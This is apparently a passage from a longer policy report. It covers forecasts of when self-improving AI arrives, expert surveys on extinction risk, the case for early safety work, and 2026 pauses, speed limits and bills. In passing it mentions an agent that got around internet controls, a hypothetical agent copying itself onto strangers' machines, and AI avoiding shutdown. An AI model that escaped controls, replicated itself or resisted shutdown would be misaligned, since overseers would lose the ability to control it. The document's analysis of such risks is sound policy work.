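AI developers give the earliest dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put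 the chance of AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, mostly defers to the group's newer timelines, which are longer than the scenario's. He prefers the forecaster Eli Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones.

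By July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions about politics and economics. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the latest arrival dates of the group.

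| Source | What counts as arrival | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (a target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Harder tests, including a long conversation and a robot assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
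| AI Impacts' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues undisturbed | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median panelist gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's forecast doesn't pass 50% until after 2050. A 40% chance within 24 years is still large for something that would change the world this much.

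### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from the definitions. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

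Alexander avoids some of this by forecasting several milestones separately. His median estimate is that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will come four years after AI that can do 90% of knowledge work. He estimates ten years from the knowledge-work milestone to AI that could make a century of technological progress in one year, and the same to the point where people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Medians don't add exactly, but this puts the last two milestones around the mid-2040s. Someone with these views could truthfully say powerful AI is eight years away or nearly twenty, depending on which milestone they meant.

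The timing premise requires the software company's agent to improve itself and stay online. None of these milestones quite matches that, since the agent doesn't have to do most jobs, assemble a model car or outperform professionals in every field. By 2025, agents could improve themselves in the modest sense of editing a scaffold and scoring higher, so anyone who predicted around 2010 that self-improving AI was a decade or two away was right in that sense. For an intelligence explosion, the premise is still a forecast, and the surveys probably give dates that are too late for a system that is dangerous without being good at everything.

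Forecasters also disagree about whether automated research will speed up further research. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at today's pace. If the pace doubles after two years and every two years after that, the work takes five years. If a compute shortage instead halves the pace after two years, the work takes 18 years. Progress during the first two years would be the same in both cases. Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and thinks it could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical". He expects the world's compute supply to become a bottleneck around 2028.

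It also matters who is surveyed. Staff at AI companies have the advantage of seeing models before release, but their employers raise money on the promise of rapid progress. Conference researchers have less commercial reason to exaggerate, but many work on narrow problems and may rarely think about the whole field. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or so, but nobody knows how well that skill extends to forecasts about 2050.

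### Surveys on an intelligence explosion and extreme outcomes

AI Impacts has also asked researchers in its surveys how likely the argument for the feedback loop is to be broadly correct. In that argument, AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Since 2016, a majority have given it about an even chance or better. But when the 2016 survey asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than people within two years of matching them, the median answer was 10%. These answers can be consistent, because a researcher may expect faster progress in general without expecting one system to pull far ahead in two years. They suggest that many researchers accept a moderate version of the growth premise but consider a sudden jump in AI's abilities unlikely.

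The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents and included several differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts invited far more people than responded, and researchers who worry about the subject may have been more likely to take part.

Forecasts differ much more between types of forecaster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

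The Institute then brought 22 people from the two camps together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which is close to the survival premise. But they expected the answers to the best such questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their disagreement seems to depend mostly on how readily they expect the world to change, which a few more years of tests won't settle.

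Individual estimates vary even more. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft last updated in 2023, lists figures from 0.05%, by the researcher James Fodor, to nearly 100%, by Yudkowsky. The figures cover different outcomes, from extinction to a permanent loss of control, so they aren't strictly comparable. Some people also gave different estimates for different conditions. Adam Gleave put the chance of significant harm at 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a moderate effort and 10–20% with the best effort.

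The list includes the workings for one estimate, which help to show how much timing matters. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to get the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

The first of Carlsmith's six probabilities is the chance that powerful planning systems become feasible by then. If that were certain, his estimate would rise only from about 5% to 8%. Nate Soares of MIRI used the same six steps and got 77%, so he must have given each step a probability of at least 77%. Over a period as long as Carlsmith's, people who agree completely on timing can still differ tenfold on the risk, because they disagree about whether the systems would seek power and whether anyone could stop them. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

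A newer study with a broader panel addresses a different question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 international experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The experts considered familiar problems such as fraud and discrimination alongside cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists among the main findings that many of these risks could have catastrophic outcomes. This suggests that serious harm from AI is a mainstream concern, but the finding concerns severity and gives no date for self-improving systems. Mandel found from public forecasts and opinion data that people perceived a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from human-level AI than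 from other existential risks, though such perceptions can follow the news as much as the evidence.

### How forecasts of benchmarks turned out

It is too early to check forecasts for 2050, but the dates of some shorter-term forecasts have passed. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score that AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

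Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had also thought it unlikely that AI would score as high as it did on three other benchmarks, and the superforecasters had thought it less likely than the experts did. In 2026 the Institute again judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

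These misses are a reason to move the later dates in the table earlier, particularly those from superforecasters. It is unclear how much earlier, because benchmark scores have often improved faster than practical use. Someone who predicted every benchmark correctly might still be wrong by decades about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and advised people to stop training radiologists. Software did become very good at reading some scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

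### How much weight expert opinion can bear

People become good at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and soon learn how each one turned out. Weather forecasters get this practice, but the arrival of self-improving AI is a single event. Knowing how to train a model helps someone predict the next year or two, but helps little with predicting how society, hardware supplies and research will interact over twenty years.

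Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's work. Alexander mostly adopts the AI Futures Project's dates, so his estimate adds little independent evidence to theirs. Kruel sent later interviewees a list of the people who had already answered.

Expert opinion is therefore a poor way to choose between 2032 and 2050. It is more useful for judging whether a possibility is too remote to bother with, since that depends much less on getting the date right. All eight people who gave Kruel the dates discussed here, including those who thought extinction absurdly unlikely, put the chance of human-level AI within about twenty years at 10% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's cautious panel now gives 40% by 2050, which implies a good deal more than 10% for a similar period. Nearly everyone willing to give a number supports the weak form of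 the timing premise, which requires only that such systems might arrive in the medium term. MIRI goes further than the Institute's experts or the researchers in AI Impacts' survey in saying that it would be moderately surprising if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

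## The case for and against acting early

Forecasts for powerful AI range from 2028 to beyond 2050, so people must decide when to start safety work without knowing how long they have. According to the lead-time premise, they must start before the danger is obvious.

### Why waiting for proof can fail

Suppose a safety measure takes M years to develop and adopt. Convincing proof of the danger takes W years to appear, and the danger itself arrives after an unknown T years. People who wait for proof have the measure ready after W + M years, so they are too late whenever

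T < W + M.

Even people who start work on safety measures today will be too late if the danger arrives before they finish. An early start makes the difference only if the danger arrives after their work would be finished but before work started later would be.

For example, suppose the measure takes five years and proof is three years away. Suppose also that the danger has a 4% chance of arriving in each of the next 20 years and a 20% chance of never arriving.

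| When the danger arrives | Chance | Start now | Wait for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | Too late | Too late |
| Between 5 and 8 years | 12% | In time | Too late |
| Between 8 and 20 years | 48% | In time | In time |
| Never | 20% | Money wasted | No money spent |

Waiting is too late in 32% of cases and starting now is too late in 20%, so starting now lowers the chance of being too late by 12 percentage points. For a measure that took eight years, starting now would lower it by the same 12 points but would still be too late in 32% of cases. A long lead time is therefore a reason to start early, but it also makes an early start less likely to be enough.

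Whether 12 percentage points justify the expense depends on the cost of acting needlessly. Suppose the harm would be $100 billion and the measure would prevent half of it if ready in time. An early start then saves 0.12 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $6 billion on average. But in 20% of cases the danger never comes and the money spent on the measure is wasted. If the measure costs $10 billion, the expected waste is $2 billion and starting early is worthwhile. If it costs $50 billion, the expected waste is $10 billion and waiting is better. The break-even cost is $30 billion. Requiring companies to report accidents would cost far less than that, but slowing down the whole AI industry could cost far more.

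The answer also depends on whether people can recover from the harm. Suppose the danger instead causes $10 billion of repairable damage a year, and the measure halves this from the day it is ready. Waiting then adds at most three years of damage at the full rate, and an early start saves about $4 billion on average. Extinction is permanent, so its harm is not limited to those years. If the danger had even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and the measure halved that chance, an early start would save 4.8 million lives on average.

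Delay can do irreversible harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slower AI means later cures, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

### How long proof and adoption take

Technical fixes can be quick once people understand a fault, as with the Morris worm, but computer owners may take months to install them, as with Slammer.

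Laws take longer still. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the modest measures adopted until then had "felt like all that was possible", and that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable only in the previous few months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that by September he was urging companies to set standards themselves, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly. The premise is therefore more plausible for laws and international agreements than for repairs to known faults. Nobody knows M for the deepest technical problem, making a system keep its intended goals as it improves itself, because nobody has solved it.

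### Whether safety designs need real systems

Safety work done before dangerous systems exist may be wasted because its designers are guessing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes this criticism of the pause demanded in a 2023 open letter. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving or hacking, so he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks extra time is valuable now because current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

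This objection can reverse the result of the example. Suppose a measure designed today would prevent only 30% of the harm, while one designed after the proof arrives would prevent 60%. Starting now prevents 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of the potential loss on average, and waiting prevents 0.48 × 0.6, or 29%. But people can also start now and replace the measure when they know more, which prevents 32% but means paying for two measures.

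Some preparations also depend little on what the dangerous system is like. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends 23 of them, including protection for whistleblowers, a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre, and technology for checking how a data centre is used. It favours measures that would cost little, or have other benefits, if the risk isn't real. It also warns that politicians who wait for a crisis may pass crude laws, such as a ban on new data centres.

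### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that the problem might become real one day, but that nobody could do anything useful about it yet and existing problems needed attention.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that AI researchers were more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what it would breathe there. Overpopulation on Mars would also give more warning. A colony would take generations to fill up, and its inhabitants could count themselves, so M would be short compared with the time between proof and disaster, which might be only days for a self-improving agent.

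Ng's case against acting early was stronger in 2015 than it would be now. Agents that edited their own scaffolds with measurable success arrived about ten years later, so a five-year project could have started in 2020 and still finished in time. A project that started in 2015 might well have produced safeguards for a kind of AI that nobody built. But Ng couldn't have known in 2015 that the work could wait five years, and a few researchers on the problem would have cost very little.

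### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure larger

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend shouldn't give it to her, because it would only let her climb higher before she falls.

The argument about AI has four premises. AI will eventually have a safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when that failure happens. And people shouldn't do things they expect to make matters worse.

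The argument against early safety measures can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose AI without safety measures is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people, while AI with them has a 10% chance of failing and killing a million. The measures would raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 100,000, and would have to cut the chance of failure to 1% to break even. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become reliable enough, because it always depends on fallible people and devices. It also requires great precision, which destruction does not. If AI is used for both safety and harm, they expect the harmful uses to overcome the protective ones at some point, even if the two are usually in balance.

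The case against acting early considers only the size of the first disaster, but what matters is the total harm. If developers keep making AI more powerful after an early disaster, the world suffers both that disaster and the later, larger one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is clearly right, even though it means the first successful attack is larger. They reply that with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and an early one might lead people to take more care.

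The dispute is largely about whether accidents slow developers down, and the record for 2026 is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses and many bills, but Trajectory Labs still ran its careless test in October, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. These accidents killed nobody, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people would probably have a much stronger effect.

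The argument also doesn't apply equally to every precaution. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber can grab them as she falls. Limits on what an agent can reach online are similar, since they make an accident less likely and smaller. Slowing the development of more powerful AI is like keeping the climber lower. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

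### Whether restrictions concentrate power

A rule strict enough to stop every careless builder would also cover many people doing nothing dangerous. Some authority would have to decide who may train, publish or run a model, and it could abuse that power or serve the companies it was meant to control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, making a similar objection. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch, and that large laboratories would use the rules to shut out competitors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

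Open research might suffer most, because independent scientists can't examine how a model works or alter it without open weights. Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack also relied partly on an open-weight model.

Most proposals address the complaint about competition by exempting small companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for companies that are not at the frontier. The exemption answers that complaint well, but it leaves a serious gap in the careless-release scenario because it also applies to a small software company running an unsupervised agent.

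Doing nothing can also concentrate power. IFP points out that a laboratory that automates its research could develop internal models far ahead of anything the public can use. It therefore wants early rules that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Rules about what people do with agents seem to fit these conditions better than rules about who may do research. For instance, a law could make owners liable for break-ins by their agents without stopping anyone from publishing a model.

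### Whether careful builders should go first

Jeff Clune helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that humanity will inevitably build such AI, so people who care about safety should work on it to make it go as well as possible. He expects the benefits, including cures for all diseases, to outweigh the risks. He also says, citing his own work, that self-improving methods can find and repair weaknesses in other models.

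Clune's argument would be stronger if it included a claim he doesn't make, that careful builders must finish first. If careless people will build self-improving AI anyway, it would help if careful people already had a better system to defend against it.

However, acting first doesn't stop others from acting later. In the earlier example with 99 careful actors and one reckless one, the chance of a careless release was about 55%, and adding another careful actor would leave it about the same. The new actor helps only by providing defences or persuading others to take more care. Careless people can also use whatever careful researchers publish.

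Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its date may not be fixed, and another builder may also bring the danger closer. If Clune's company made every date in the example a year earlier, even an immediate start on safety would be too late in 24% of cases instead of 20%.

Amodei, who runs the AI laboratory Anthropic, rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company sets an example, which competitors copy to attract staff and customers. He admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic draws others into the race while its own safety standards remain badly inadequate. Clune's argument is reasonable for researchers who mostly develop defences, but much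 weaker for those who mostly make AI improve itself faster.

### From Asilomar to the employees' letter

People called for limits on self-improving AI before there were agents that could improve themselves. In January 2017 AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in California, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published 23 principles from the meeting. One was that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to very rapid growth should be subject to strict safety and control measures. In principle this applies to anyone, but compliance is voluntary. The software company might also reply that the principle didn't cover its program, because it had designed the program to fix bugs and had merely left on its permission to edit itself.

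Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. One of their "red lines" was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The software company's agent crosses this line when it copies itself to strangers' machines, though its makers approved the edits to its code. The scientists also asked governments to register models above certain thresholds of compute or capability. A government would then know who had trained a large model, but not who was running a copy of it.

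AI companies have also written their own safety policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and says more than 16 companies had committed to having one by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Some policies set thresholds for AI that can do AI research. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it makes a model generation's worth of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

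Such thresholds don't cover a careless outsider. They measure how much a model speeds up the company's own research, so they would not detect a stray agent that slowly improves its scaffold on stolen machines. They also bind a company only for as long as it chooses. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

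A company that pauses alone also loses business if others carry on. Alaga and Schuett therefore proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers should pause related work too. In a July 2026 letter with a similar aim, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Fortune (2026) explains that this ability requires a way to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to every company at once.

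IFP finds some evidence for the letter's claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but considers its claims about the risks and the remedy harder to test. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an earlier post by the blogger thezvi, supports the remedy by arguing that coordination will come too late unless people lay the groundwork beforehand. The tools in the letter would apply to frontier AI, so they might eventually detect a large secret training run but not an agent on a rented server.

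### The 2026 pauses and the proposed speed limit

Amodei's September essay proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. His November essay proposed a law based on five principles. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set safety conditions for further progress and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

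The speed limit is a waiting period before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exception for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company may lengthen that wait.

A fixed wait between generations matters more as development gets faster. Suppose the first generation takes 90 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. Ten generations then take about 400 days, and even an unlimited number would take no more than 450. Adding a 14-day wait to each generation raises the total for ten to about 540 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days raises it to between 1,000 and 1,300. The wait doesn't change the returns to research, but because it never shrinks, it prevents an unlimited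 number of generations from fitting into a few months.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no safety or security incident led to the training delay, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September after another agent got around its internet controls. Anthropic's delay is therefore the better example of acting early, although it came after months of accidents across the industry.

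Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They may catch a problem like the one OpenAI's staff noticed but failed to escalate. However, thezvi thinks the laboratories have not given all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

None of these steps directly affects a careless outsider, but they could help indirectly because open-weight models tend to follow closed ones within months. If open developers depend on copying the leaders, a six-week delay at the frontier postpones dangerous open models by about six weeks. If they don't, the delay only lets them catch up with the leaders.

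### Laws and bills in December 2026

The table shows how the main laws and some pending US bills would apply to a small company that puts an agent online, built on someone else's open-weight model. The details of most of the bills come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and those of the shutdown bill come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The threshold for the proposed ban comes from Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

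| Law or bill | Status | Would it reach the small company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Hardly; the duties fall mainly on the model's developer |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No; it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No; it covers frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | No; emergency orders would apply to frontier developers |
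| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | No; it covers systems with over $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Perhaps, if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Proposed | Yes; victims could sue the operators of agents that hack them |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Perhaps; it would create security standards for organisations that use agents |

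The strongest emergency powers target the largest companies, but they have gaps even there. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

Anthropic's draft bill also applies only to the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer, and a federal judge would have to approve the order. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would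 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would give AI companies a broader duty of care, create a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the superintelligence ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. His bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Landes reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. This might deter a careless engineer who knew about the law, but an agent built on a smaller model could fall below the bill's threshold.

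Under ordinary liability law, courts can already order careless owners, including small companies, to pay for damage, and Amodei wants any new law to leave this untouched. But a company with $1 million can't pay for $100 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer that had to pay claims would have reason to ask what the company's AI agent can access.

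Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump, who has rejected a slowdown. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

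Almost ten years after Asilomar, the United States has no federal law that limits recursive self-improvement. Lieu and Moran responded to a disclosure with a bill within two days, but four months later it was still in committee.
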